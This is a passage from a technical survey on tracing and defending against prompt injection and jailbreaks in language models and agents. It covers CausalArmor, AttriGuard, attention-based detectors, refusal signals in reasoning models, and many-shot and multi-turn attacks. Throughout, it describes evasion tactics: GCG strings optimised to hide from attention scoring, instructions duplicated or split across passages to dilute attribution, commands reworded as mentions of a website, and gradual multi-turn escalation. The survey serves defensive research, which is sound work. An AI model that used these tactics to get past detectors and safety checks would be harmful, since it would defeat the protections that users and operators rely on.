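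AttnTrace can also investigate closed models by using Llama-3.1-8B in place of the model that wrote the output. In one case, GPT-4o-mini had recommended accepting an 18,350-word research paper that contained a hidden instruction to review it favourably. AttnTrace took 36 seconds and ranked the passage with the instruction first. The scores describe how Llama processes another model's reply, but the substitution worked well for GPT-5 on MuSiQue, where removing the passages identified using Llama reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to 0%.

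### Attackers who know the method

TracLLM's argument against an informed attacker is a proof covering outputs that appear exactly when every passage in a certain set is present, and outputs that appear exactly when at least one is. In both cases, the passages in the set have positive Shapley values and all others have a value of zero. Exact Shapley values therefore keep the whole set in the top $K$, as long as it has at most $K$ passages.

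Real models don't behave this neatly, and the software only estimates the values. An attacker can also plant more than $K$ passages. The proposed fix is to remove the top $K$, check whether the output changes, and repeat if it doesn't. With ten injected instructions, this took 2.1 rounds on average and achieved a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.80.

The AttnTrace paper tests its method against an attack designed to evade it. The attack uses a variant of GCG to optimise a string attached to one planted passage, so that the model gives the false answer while assigning little attention to the passage. It succeeded on 94% of questions with the string at the start of the passage and on 98% with it at the end. AttnTrace still ranked the planted passage first every time the attack succeeded, because the search couldn't lower attention to the level of clean passages while still producing the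 false answer.

This test is weaker than it looks because the attack minimised average attention over all the tokens in the passage, while AttnTrace scores a passage by the five tokens that receive the most attention. An attacker who targeted those five tokens would be optimising against the actual score.

### Narrowing the text before detection

AttnTrace can also help a detector that works poorly on long text. It selects the three passages that most influenced the reply, and the detector reads only those. On full MuSiQue documents, the detector DataSentinel flagged every document, including the clean ones. On the selected passages, its false positive rate was 6%, and it missed between 0% and 21% of attacks, depending on the attack type.

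The selection also helped Attention Tracker, mainly on attacks it had been missing. Its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.95 for a plain injected instruction, but was already 0.98 or higher on four of the six attack types. The selection can't start until the model finishes its reply, and it takes 10 to 20 seconds unless several processors share the work. It is therefore better suited to checking a reply before anyone relies on it than to screening every step an agent takes.

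### Comparing influences on a tool call

When an agent is the target, the damage usually comes from a tool call, such as a payment or an email. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, compare how much the user's request and each piece of untrusted text contribute to a proposed call. For a call $Y$ in context $C$, the influence of a part $X$ is its deletion score, computed with log-probabilities:

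$$\Delta_X = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the agent proposes to email a private file to a stranger.

| Context | Log-probability of the call |
|---|---|
| Full context | −2 |
| User's request removed | −3 |
| Web page removed | −14 |

The request's influence is $-2-(-3)=1$ and the page's is $-2-(-14)=12$. Without the request, the call would be about 2.7 times less likely. Without the page, it would be about 160,000 times less likely. CausalArmor flags a passage when its influence exceeds that of the request, so it flags the page. (The method divides both numbers by the length of the call. This can't change which is larger, but it matters when an operator sets a safety margin between them.)

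CausalArmor checks only calls to tools that can do damage, such as those that send, write or execute something. Many commercial models don't provide the log-probabilities CausalArmor needs, so it estimates them with a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B.

When a passage is flagged, another model rewrites it to remove instructions and keep facts, and the agent then chooses its action again instead of having its call blocked. The software also blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the passage, because that reasoning may repeat the attacker's demand. When the reasoning was left in, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

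The table compares CausalArmor on the AgentDojo benchmark with PromptArmor, a defence that has a language model clean all outside text without any attribution. Attack success is for the benchmark's standard injection, and time is relative to the undefended agent when there is no attack.

| Agent model | Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 53.6% | 32.5% | 1.00 |
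| | PromptArmor | 41.2% | 0.6% | 2.44 |
| | CausalArmor | 56.3% | 0.6% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 89.4% | 2.3% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 74.2% | 0.0% | 2.20 |
| | CausalArmor | 82.5% | 0.0% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 92.8% | 5.1% | 1.00 |
| | PromptArmor | 77.3% | 0.1% | 1.78 |
| | CausalArmor | 86.6% | 0.1% | 1.22 |

Cleaning only the passages that attribution flagged stopped as many of these attacks as cleaning everything, but it saved time and let the agent finish more tasks because it left harmless text alone. Even so, CausalArmor reduced task completion by six or seven percentage points on the two stronger models.

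Kim and colleagues also tested CausalArmor with DoomArena, in which a language model acts as the attacker, reading the conversation and rewriting entries in a shop's product database to fit it. On Gemini 3 Pro, 88.9% of these attacks succeeded without a defence and 3.7% with CausalArmor. However, this attacker doesn't optimise its text to lower the influence score. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew which model estimates the scores could do this, and they advise operators to keep that model secret or change it regularly.

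### Running the step again with weaker text

In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test whether an agent would still make the same tool call if outside text could inform it but not command it. Before each tool call, a language model rewrites what the tools have returned so far. It puts structured data into plain sentences and turns commands into descriptions, so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send the report. The agent then repeats the current step with the rewritten text and the same record of past actions, so that small, harmless differences in planning don't build up over a long task.

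If the second run produces the same call, AttriGuard lets the original call go ahead. If the second run uses the same tool with different details, a language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task. If the second run doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. This comparison needs no log-probabilities, so it works with any commercial model.

The next table shows AttriGuard's results on AgentDojo, with attack success averaged over four standard injections. The CaMeL defence makes the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text. The last column comes from a separate test on 61 cases, in which an automated attacker knew how the defence worked, saw which calls it blocked, and had 200 attempts per case.

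| Agent model | Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success | Seconds per task | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 57.6% | 16.9% | 11 | – |
| | PromptArmor | 54.4% | 0.5% | 21 | 29.5% |
| | CaMeL | 38.0% | 0.0% | 165 | – |
| | AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0.0% | 32 | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 59.8% | 15.5% | 14 | – |
| | PromptArmor | 56.5% | 1.1% | 18 | 41.0% |
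| | CaMeL | 37.0% | 0.0% | 105 | – |
| | AttriGuard | 54.4% | 0.0% | 41 | 9.8% |

The adaptive results are the best evidence for AttriGuard, because PromptArmor looked almost as good until the attacker could adapt. More than doubling the attempts, to 500, didn't raise the 6.6% attack success rate against AttriGuard on Gemini. That is four successes in 61 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. The rise in completed tasks on Gemini is odd for a defence that can only block calls. It may come from random variation, or from an instruction about grouping tool calls that AttriGuard adds to the agent's prompt.

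As with CausalArmor, the rewriting provides much of the security. In a test on GPT-4.1-mini, an agent that worked directly from the rewritten text also had an attack success rate of 0%. But when there was no attack, it completed only 61.8% of tasks, compared with 70.6% for the full method, which gives the agent the original text and uses the rewritten version only as a check. With the weakest level of rewriting, which leaves commands as commands, 12.2% of attacks succeeded.

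CausalArmor's and AttriGuard's developers each tested their own agent defence, and neither paper includes the other's method. Both teams tested PromptArmor with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it reduced task completion by 12 points in CausalArmor's tests and by only 3 in AttriGuard's. CausalArmor's main advantage over PromptArmor is that it preserves task completion, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

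### When outside text should influence the agent

Many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on text that someone else wrote. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email. The agent proposes a payment to the account number on the invoice, with a log-probability of −3. The log-probability falls to −11 without the user's request, and it falls to −27 without the invoice because the agent can't guess the account number. The invoice's influence is 24 and the request's is 8, so CausalArmor would flag the invoice even though the agent is doing what the user wanted. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem, in which causal signals make legitimate tool use look like an attack.

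An investigator using a traceback method must still judge whether the returned passages are malicious. TracLLM and AttnTrace return the most influential passages for any output, and for a correct answer these are the supporting evidence. Even when an attack has occurred, most of the returned passages may be benign. With a single injected instruction and five returned passages, TracLLM's precision was 0.24.

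CausalArmor relies on its second step, in which a model cleans the invoice. That model receives the user's request and the proposed tool, and should leave the account number in place so the agent can propose the same payment again. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a landlord's notice, which announces a rent increase but also contains an injected demand for payment. After the cleaning, the agent went on to update the rent. Attribution can't separate the rent increase from the injected demand because both come from the same document, so the cleaning model has to determine which one the user meant.

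AttriGuard tries to separate facts from commands before it measures anything. The rewritten invoice still contains the account number, so the agent should still make the payment in the second run. This separation becomes difficult when the user lets outside text decide what the agent does, for example by asking it to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit. AttriGuard treats such cases as out of scope and excludes them from the benchmark, along with attacks that need no tool call. The 0% attack success rates therefore don't cover these excluded cases, which make up 62 of the 944 attack cases.

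AttriGuard's remaining failures show that the boundary isn't sharp. In every successful adaptive attack, the attacker wanted the agent to visit a particular website. The search succeeded by replacing the command with a mention that more information was available there. An agent trying to be thorough may then visit the site in both runs, so the call passes. He et al. argue that the attribution is correct in such cases because the visit is a plausible part of the user's task. The user may still not want it, and opening the page would give the attacker another chance to put text in front of the agent.

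### When several passages share the work

An attacker can also weaken the evidence by repeating an instruction in several passages. CausalArmor removes one passage at a time, so it underestimates the influence of redundant text, as such methods usually do. In the web page example, suppose two pages contain the same injected instruction. The call's log-probability might be −2 with both pages, −2.3 with either one removed, and −14 with both removed. Each page then has an influence of 0.3, which is less than the request's influence of 1, so CausalArmor flags neither.

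Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker could in theory spread the influence this thinly, but argue that it is hard in practice because an attack usually needs one decisive passage that turns the preparation into a command. Their case studies from AgentDojo fit that description. The argument is reasonable for an instruction split into different pieces, but it doesn't cover identical copies, which are much easier to write. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring groups of passages in future work. TracLLM already does this, but it takes minutes per output.

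AttnTrace still found most of the fragments when researchers split an injected instruction into four and scattered them through the three document collections. Its recall was between 0.77 and 0.87 when it returned five passages, and between 0.88 and 0.98 when it returned ten, though more than half of those ten contained no injected text. The attacked model resisted these injections when it had a task from the user, so the researchers removed the user's instruction for this test, and the results may not apply to an agent in the middle of a task.

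AttriGuard weakens all the outside text at once without deciding which passage is responsible, so repeating an instruction shouldn't help the attacker. Splitting an instruction across batches of tool results might help, because the rewriting model handles each new batch separately. If each fragment reads as a plain fact, the model has no instruction to weaken, even if the fragments together amount to a command.

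## Long inputs, long reasoning and many turns

Any long text can draw attention away from the user's instruction, whether or not it contains an attack. If an attention head scores every token equally, a 20-token instruction gets 17% of its attention when the input also has 100 tokens of data (20/120), but only about 1% when it has 2,000 (20/2,020). A detector that treats low attention to the instruction as a sign of attack can therefore flag an ordinary long document.

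### Separating dilution from an attack

A head that favours the instruction resists this dilution only partly. Suppose it scores each instruction token higher than each data token by $s$, before softmax turns the scores into weights. With $m$ instruction tokens and $n$ data tokens, the instruction's share of the attention is

$$\frac{m e^{s}}{m e^{s} + n}$$

With $s = 1.6$, a 20-token instruction gets half of the attention beside 100 data tokens but only about 5% beside 2,000. For the instruction to keep half, the head would need an advantage of $s = 4.6$.

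An injection also dilutes attention by adding text. In the equal-scores case, a 60-token injection lowers the instruction's share of attention from 17% to 11% when there are 100 data tokens, a fall of a third. With 2,000 data tokens, the share falls only from 0.99% to 0.96%, which is less than it would vary from ordinary differences in document length. Part of the signal on short prompts may therefore come from the injection's length, and that part would be almost absent on long prompts.

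As with probes that learn shortcuts, the cleanest control is harmless text of the same length as the injection, in the same place. The fixed suffix length in Hu and colleagues' study of Attention Slipping also controlled for length. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, used a slightly weaker control. They had a language model rewrite 272 attack emails to remove the injected instruction and keep the rest. The resulting pairs control for the surrounding text but not for the length of the injection.

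### Attention Tracker on agent tasks

On those emails, Attention Tracker still had an average AUROC of 0.89, so the distraction effect doesn't depend only on the length of the surrounding text. The method did much worse on AgentDojo, where injections sit inside long, structured tool results. Kawasaki and Lee tested it and their own variant, AttnDA, on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives average AUROCs, first after training on short synthetic prompts, as in the original method, and then after training on examples from the same dataset as the test.

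| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic training | AttnDA, synthetic training | Attention Tracker, same-dataset training | AttnDA, same-dataset training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts (deepset) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Emails (LLMail-Inject) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Tool results (InjecAgent) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Agent tasks (AgentDojo) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

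Choosing the attention heads on AgentDojo itself raised Attention Tracker's score there only from 0.57 to 0.62. The selection rule seems to be part of the problem, because it keeps only heads whose attention to the instruction falls under attack. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads shifted towards the instruction on AgentDojo instead. The injection's content could cause this shift, as could chance differences in length between the clean and attacked examples. Dilution by the injected text can't, since extra data can only lower the instruction's share of attention.

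AttnDA uses every head and lets each count in either direction. If $\mu_N$ and $\mu_A$ are a head's average share of attention on the instruction in normal and attacked prompts, and $\sigma_N^2$ and $\sigma_A^2$ are the variances, the head's weight is

$$w = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_N}{(1-\varepsilon)(\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_A^2) + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a constant that stops heads with tiny variances from dominating. The detector multiplies each head's share by its weight and adds up the results. Heads that shift towards the instruction under attack get positive weights, and on AgentDojo they held 27.1% of the total squared weight. On the other datasets they held at most 3.6%.

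AttnDA's AUROC of 0.94 depends on having training examples from AgentDojo. When the researchers trained it on any of the other three datasets, it scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. When they trained it on AgentDojo, it scored 0.81 to 0.86 on the other three. A classifier trained on the model's final-layer activations transferred worse. After training on AgentDojo, it scored 0.91 on that dataset but only 0.54 to 0.56 on the others.

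The AgentDojo results come from only 51 examples, which the researchers split between training and testing. The 95% interval around 0.94 runs from about 0.84 to 1.00 and doesn't include the uncertainty from the small training set. About a quarter of the heads didn't keep a stable direction when the researchers resampled the data. Attention Tracker's collapse on these tasks is more credible than the exact figure for its replacement, particularly since *PIShield* had already reported false alarms on long clean documents.

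### Memory and compute

Attention-based detectors can also use a lot of memory. Fast attention software never stores the full table of weights between all pairs of tokens, but Kawasaki and Lee's implementation stores one for every head. At 2,048 tokens, this raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB. The classifier that uses final-layer activations needed 2.2 GB.

These tables grow with the square of the input length. If the extra 7.9 GB grew at that rate, an input of 8,192 tokens would need about 126 GB beyond the model's normal use. Most of this is avoidable because both detectors use only the last token's weights. Qwen2-1.5B has 336 heads, so at 2,048 tokens the full tables hold about 1.4 billion numbers, of which the detectors need about 700,000. The researchers suggest computing only those but haven't implemented this.

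Long prompts also greatly increase the compute that deletion needs. Scoring every token in a 200-token prompt takes 201 model runs. A 20,000-token prompt takes 20,001 runs, each on at least 100 times as much text, so total compute grows by a factor of about 10,000 or more. A gradient still takes one forward and one backward pass, and its compute grows by a factor of 100 or somewhat more, because the compute for attention grows faster than the length of the text. The backward pass also needs the activations from every layer, so software must store or recompute them.

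Gradients can be computed on long inputs where deleting one token at a time would take too much compute, but they can be nearly useless there. In the TracLLM tests, gradient scores identified only 4% of the malicious passages. Deleting one passage at a time is a more practical compromise, since a 20,000-token input contains only 200 passages of 100 tokens.

### When the model reasons before replying

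A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its reply, and this text becomes part of its input. An attack can therefore work by changing the reasoning, which then changes the reply. If $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is a possible reasoning text, the probability of refusal is

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{refuse} \mid x, r)$$

The prompt appears in both factors. Scoring prompt tokens with one finished reasoning text held fixed measures only their influence on the second factor.

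In an invented example, a model writes either cautious reasoning, after which it always refuses, or permissive reasoning, after which it always complies. Adding a phrase to the prompt lowers the chance of cautious reasoning from 90% to 20%, so the refusal rate falls by 70 percentage points. But attribution that holds the reasoning fixed gives the phrase a score of zero, because the phrase affects the answer only by changing which reasoning the model writes. An ordinary gradient also misses this effect, because it can't pass through the random choice of each reasoning token.

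Deleting each prompt token in turn and letting the model reason again would capture each token's whole effect. For a 1,000-token prompt, with ten samples per deletion and 5,000 tokens of reasoning per sample, the model would have to generate about 50 million tokens. When the refusal rate is near 50%, ten samples also give an estimate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the effect of a single word would usually be too small to detect.

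In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) measured how much the outcome depends on the reasoning. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. Each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt and five replies per chain, and a judge scored every reply for compliance from 0 to 1. They then compared the standard deviation of the scores across all 25 replies with the standard deviation among replies to the same chain. If one chain always led to refusal and another always led to compliance, the overall standard deviation would be 0.5 and the within-chain standard deviation 0.

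Fixing the chain of thought reduced the spread substantially in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation within a chain was just 0.003. This is good causal evidence because the model's internal state before the reasoning begins is the same in every sample, so only the sampled text can make the outcomes diverge.

To find which part of the reasoning mattered, the researchers cut chains after each sentence and had the model finish the reasoning and the reply ten times from each cut. They used 32 prompts per model, all ones where different chains led to different outcomes. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger one, the first sentence often settled the outcome. On one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same openings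 had broadly similar effects on another model trained to imitate the same larger model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became settled more gradually.

The reasoning clearly decided the outcome on these prompts, so the results don't show how often a first sentence is decisive. The two models also differ in both size and training. The example still raises a problem for diagnosis, because someone who explains a jailbreak from one transcript may be explaining a sentence that the model would have written differently on the next attempt.

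### A refusal signal that falls at the end

The refusal signal inside a reasoning model can stay strong until the reasoning is over. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to predict refusal from a model's last-layer activations and applied it to every token of the reasoning. On harmful requests, the probe's score in several poorly aligned models rose to about the level of better-aligned models and held steady. It then dropped sharply at the fixed template tokens that close the reasoning, just before the reply. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

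The researchers then looked for attention heads that could cause the drop. They took what each head wrote to the residual stream at the closing tokens, ignored every other head, and passed the result through the probe:

$$s_h = W^\top \Delta h + b$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the head's output, and $W$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and bias. A small share of heads pushed the score strongly away from refusal. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. In two of the models, the rate had been between 19% and 38%, depending on the model and test set.

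Switching heads off matters because the head scores miss indirect effects. A head's output normally passes through later layers before it reaches the last one, where the probe was trained. The researchers acknowledge that switching heads off also has limits, because the same activations can serve other tasks, the model may compensate for the missing heads, and removing too many can make its text collapse.

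It is less certain that the steady score before the drop represents an intention to refuse. The probe was trained on harmful requests that were refused and ordinary ones that were answered, so it may partly detect harmful content, as with Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. That would explain an apparent conflict with the resampling results. Both studies include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and on some prompts its first sentence of reasoning determines whether it refuses. On those prompts, a score that stays high to the end can't be tracking the outcome, but it could be tracking the harmfulness of the request. Comparing the score in two chains of reasoning for the same prompt, one that ends in refusal and one that doesn't, would test this.

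Results from Qwen3-4B are similar. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one probe to separate harmful from harmless requests and another to separate refusals from compliance. Harmful and harmless requests were easy to tell apart throughout. Refusal and compliance were separable when reasoning was turned off, particularly in the empty space where the reasoning would have been, but they overlapped within the written reasoning. The researchers averaged over many reasoning tokens, which could have hidden a few decisive sentences.

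They also found heads that attend to the empty reasoning space. Removing these heads weakened the refusal signal more than removing random heads did, although the test measured the probe's output rather than the replies. Across four Qwen3 models, turning reasoning on raised the share of harmful responses by between 6 and 15.5 percentage points. The largest increase, from 7.6% to 23.1%, was in the 32-billion-parameter model.

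Length alone may help jailbreaks succeed. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that long benign reasoning weakens both attention to a harmful request and the refusal signal.

### Attacks spread over many examples

When an attacker fills a prompt with examples of a model complying, there may be no single decisive example. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept a harmful question fixed and placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 such examples before it. They recorded the activation at the last token and projected it onto two dimensions that mainly separate harmful from benign prompts. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the activation moved steadily from the harmful region to the benign one as they added examples.

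Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 5, the question alone produces a signal of 8, and each of 16 examples in the prompt lowers the signal by 0.5. The signal ends at 0 and the model complies. Removing any one example raises the signal only to 0.5, so the model still complies and every example gets a deletion score of zero. Restoring refusal would require removing 11 examples. Shapley values would divide the credit equally among all 16, which is correct but doesn't single out any example. Plotting the signal against the number of examples is more useful here than ranking them.

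The explanation for the drift is less secure than the drift itself. The researchers argue that reading the examples acts like a brief round of fine-tuning on them, and to a first approximation they write the resulting shift in the activation as

$$\Delta Z \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the training loss on example $i$, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\eta$ is the size of the implied training step. The formula averages over the examples. If they all push in a similar direction, adding more of them increases the shift only if $\eta$ grows as well, so the formula by itself doesn't explain why 16 examples do more than two. The plots also include only harmful examples. An equal number of harmless question-and-answer pairs would show how much of the movement comes from having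 a long context at all.

### Attacks spread over many turns

Conversations add another complication because the model's own replies become part of the attack. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied five successful conversations from Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually. They kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how many preceding turns the model could read. A probe trained on single-turn exchanges classified each token of that reply as harmful or benign.

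The probe classified fewer of the same tokens as harmful when the context included more turns, and the biggest drop usually came when the researchers added the second-to-last turn. Putting the entire history into a single user message gave nearly identical results, so the formatting that marks earlier replies as the model's own made little difference. When the researchers masked the content of those replies, the share of tokens classified as harmful rose in some conversations and barely changed in others. So the earlier replies sometimes help make the final one look benign to the probe, but the user's messages can be enough.

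The probes were more than 99% accurate on single-turn examples, but that is weak evidence of how they behave on long conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may detect some difference other than harmfulness. None of their comparisons used an unrelated, harmless history of the same length, so dilution could explain part of the trend. Another activation study, *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026), found that the refusal signal in Llama-3-8B fell from 2.35 to 0.13 after one turn of an attack and to about zero by the third.

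Length alone can't explain why such attacks succeed. Xu and colleagues kept the amount of context fixed and varied the order in which the harmful intent appeared. A gradual progression succeeded more often than a random order in six of seven tests, by 6 to 72 percentage points. In the seventh test, both orders always succeeded.

Gradual escalation also defeats detectors that look for one bad message. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) applies GradSafe to a sliding window of user messages and gives each conversation its highest window score. This takes one backward pass per user message. On 537 jailbreak conversations written by people, a three-message window had an AUROC of 0.98 when the benign conversations were synthetic. With 2,000 real benign conversations matched for number of turns, the AUROC fell to 0.76, and a threshold chosen on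 the synthetic data flagged more than 90% of them.

Single-message windows worked best on the real data. The researchers attribute this to gradient dilution, in which harmless messages pull the gradient away from the unsafe reference direction. As a simplified example, suppose a harmful message contributes a gradient of length 1 along the reference direction, and the rest of the window contributes a gradient of length 2 at right angles to it. Including the rest of the window lowers the cosine similarity with the reference from 1 to $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45.

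Taking the highest score across windows also makes false alarms more likely in longer conversations. If each window had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a conversation with ten windows would have an 18% chance. The real conversations may also include some jailbreaks, which would make the detector look worse than it is. Neither problem explains the result on 149 successful Crescendo attacks, where the single-message AUROC was 0.50 and longer windows ranked the attacks below ordinary conversations. The detector doesn't process the model's replies, and the user's messages in these attacks may contain little that is unsafe by itself.

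### Turns and reasoning steps as units

For long documents, passages have replaced tokens as the practical unit of attribution, and for reasoning, sentences are a natural choice. If $c_i$ is the average compliance score when the model continues from the first $i$ sentences of its reasoning, sentence $i$ gets the score $c_i - c_{i-1}$. These scores add up to the difference in average compliance between the full chain of thought and the prompt alone, so they satisfy completeness. They apply only to that chain, so a different chain for the same prompt needs its own analysis.

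The ranking of turns in a conversation can depend on the scoring method. *Tokengeist* (2026) describes a method that computes attribution for each token, combines it into sentence scores, and gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence. A long turn therefore can't accumulate credit just by having many sentences. But a turn with one sentence scored 0.3 ranks above a turn with ten sentences scored 0.2 each, which is the wrong order if the attack works through the combined effect of many sentences.

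*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages over each turn before looking for features, which makes attribution graphs of long conversations small enough to read. One graph covers 14 turns in which a model went from refusing to complying and finally to repeating itself. It links the final output to a feature for jailbreak prompts, and that feature to safety disclaimers in earlier turns. As with other attribution graphs, these links are hypotheses until someone tests them by intervening on the features.

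Deleting a turn raises the same problem as deleting a prompt token before a chain of thought. If the model's later replies stay in place, they still carry the effect of the deleted turn. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, therefore had the model regenerate its later replies after they replaced a turn, or a span within it, with neutral text and kept the other user messages fixed. They counted the replaced text as evidence if an unsafe-content score between 0 and 1 fell by at least 0.25. A real attacker would adapt later messages to the new replies, which this method doesn't capture. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, used the same kind of replay but dropped only the earliest messages. They found that, on average, about half of the attacker's messages were enough to reach the same result.

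Only 638 of Subramanian and colleagues' 1,217 unsafe conversations contained a span that met their standard for strong evidence. Some of the others may be attacks spread too widely for replacing one span to matter. Many may not have been clear failures. In the test set, two human annotators both confirmed an unsafe outcome in 41.9% of the conversations without such a span, compared with 84.2% of those with one.

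The researchers trained a model on these labels to find the evidence without replaying every conversation. It recovered 98.5% of the evidence that both annotators marked, compared with 69.3% for leaving out one turn at a time. To discourage the model from flagging text just because it contained alarming words, they included benign twins, which were conversations with the same scenario and similar early turns but a harmless goal. Deleting the text the model ranked highest, up to 15% of the user's words, changed 50.6% of one safety classifier's verdicts from unsafe to safe. Random deletions changed 17.7%, and deleting suspicious vocabulary changed 7.2%.

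In full replays, the same kind of deletion made 84.3% of the eligible unsafe final replies safe. This is strong evidence that the selected text mattered, but it doesn't show whether that text was the attack or the harmful request itself. Deleting the request would also produce a safe reply, even if the selected text included none of the turns that led the model to answer.

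## Defences built on these diagnoses, and attackers who adapt to them

CausalArmor and AttriGuard compute an attribution before each risky tool call and act on the result. Most defences against jailbreaks use attribution less directly. Researchers analyse some attacks, find a pattern, and build a defence around it. Such a defence can work even if the diagnosis was wrong. For example, if weakening a suffix stops an attack, weakening another part of the prompt might have stopped it too.

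There is a good case that a diagnosis guided a defence if four things are true:

1. The diagnosis predicted the fix before anyone tried it.
2. The fix works better than an equally large change to random tokens or attention heads.
3. It works better than a plain probe or text classifier, which anyone can train without a diagnosis.
4. It survives an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence.

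A defence based on a correct diagnosis can still perform worse than a simple classifier or fail against an informed attacker, so the last two requirements concern the diagnosis's usefulness more than its truth.

### Weakening the attack tokens

Token Highlighter shrinks the embeddings of the tokens with the highest gradient scores, and it is one of the few defences compared with a control that shrinks random tokens. On Vicuna-7B, choosing tokens by gradient score accounts for about 69% of the fall in attack success, and shrinking random tokens would have achieved the rest. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it accounts for only 12% of the fall.

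Hu and colleagues later measured how Token Highlighter affects attention. As they increased its strength, GCG attacks succeeded less often and the model's attention to the harmful request recovered. They found the same with SmoothLLM, a defence that makes randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the replies. These results fit their account of Attention Slipping, but damaging a suffix would probably lower both its success rate and its share of attention, whether or not one causes the other.

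Their own defence, Attention Sharpening, acts on attention directly. It divides each head's attention scores by a temperature $T$ below 1 before softmax turns them into weights. If $\alpha_i$ is the original weight on prompt token $i$, the new weight is

$$\alpha_i' = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_j\Big)\,\frac{\alpha_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j \alpha_j^{1/T}}$$

where the sums run over the prompt's tokens. The prompt keeps the same total attention, but tokens that already had large weights gain at the expense of the others. Suppose a prompt has one request token with weight 0.3 and one suffix token with weight 0.7. At $T = 0.5$, the formula squares the weights and rescales them, which gives about 0.16 and 0.84. The request ends up with even less attention than the attack had left it.

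Hu and colleagues expect their defence to work whether attention concentrates on the request or on the attack text. In the first case, they expect the model to detect the harm and refuse. In the second, they expect it to attend too little to the request to give a useful harmful answer, so the defence would work by making Attention Slipping worse. Because they predict success in both cases, a lower attack success rate can't confirm the diagnosis.

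The table gives averages over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The win rate is how often, on ordinary prompts, GPT-4 preferred the model's replies over those of an older OpenAI model.

| Defence | Attack success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 83.2% |
| Token Highlighter | 0.48 | 82.9% |
| Attention Sharpening | 0.51 | 80.7% |
| SmoothLLM | 0.29 | 66.1% |

Attention Sharpening did about as well as Token Highlighter, and it needs no gradients or extra model runs. The attack success rate without a defence is 1.00 because the researchers tested only prompts that had already worked. Some of those attacks probably worked by a narrow margin and would fail after almost any disturbance, so the comparison needs a control that randomly changes attention by the same amount.

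The researchers also ran the GCG search directly against the sharpened models. The average success rate fell from 0.42 without the defence to 0.23 at $T = 0.2$. Qwen2.5-7B, where the rate fell from 0.63 to 0.11, accounts for about two-thirds of that drop. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell only from 0.11 to 0.09. Sharpening may also make attacks harder to find without making them rarer. When one attention weight is close to 1, small changes to the suffix barely affect attention, so the gradient gives the search little guidance.

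### Suppressing the hijack

Hijacking Suppression follows more clearly from its diagnosis. Ben-Tov and colleagues had found that blocking attention from a GCG suffix to the chat template tokens stopped nearly every attack, so weakening the same path should stop many of them. Suffix tokens aren't labelled in deployment, so the defence ranks all contributions from the user's tokens to the template tokens by attention weight and multiplies the top 1% by 0.1.

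In the earlier two-dimensional example, the request contributed $(1,0)$ and the suffix $(3,1)$, which gave the suffix 76% of the dominance. Multiplying the suffix's contribution by 0.1 makes it $(0.3, 0.1)$ and the total $(1.3, 0.1)$. The suffix's share is then $(0.3 \times 1.3 + 0.1 \times 0.1)/(1.3^2 + 0.1^2)$, or about 24%, and the request has the other 76%.

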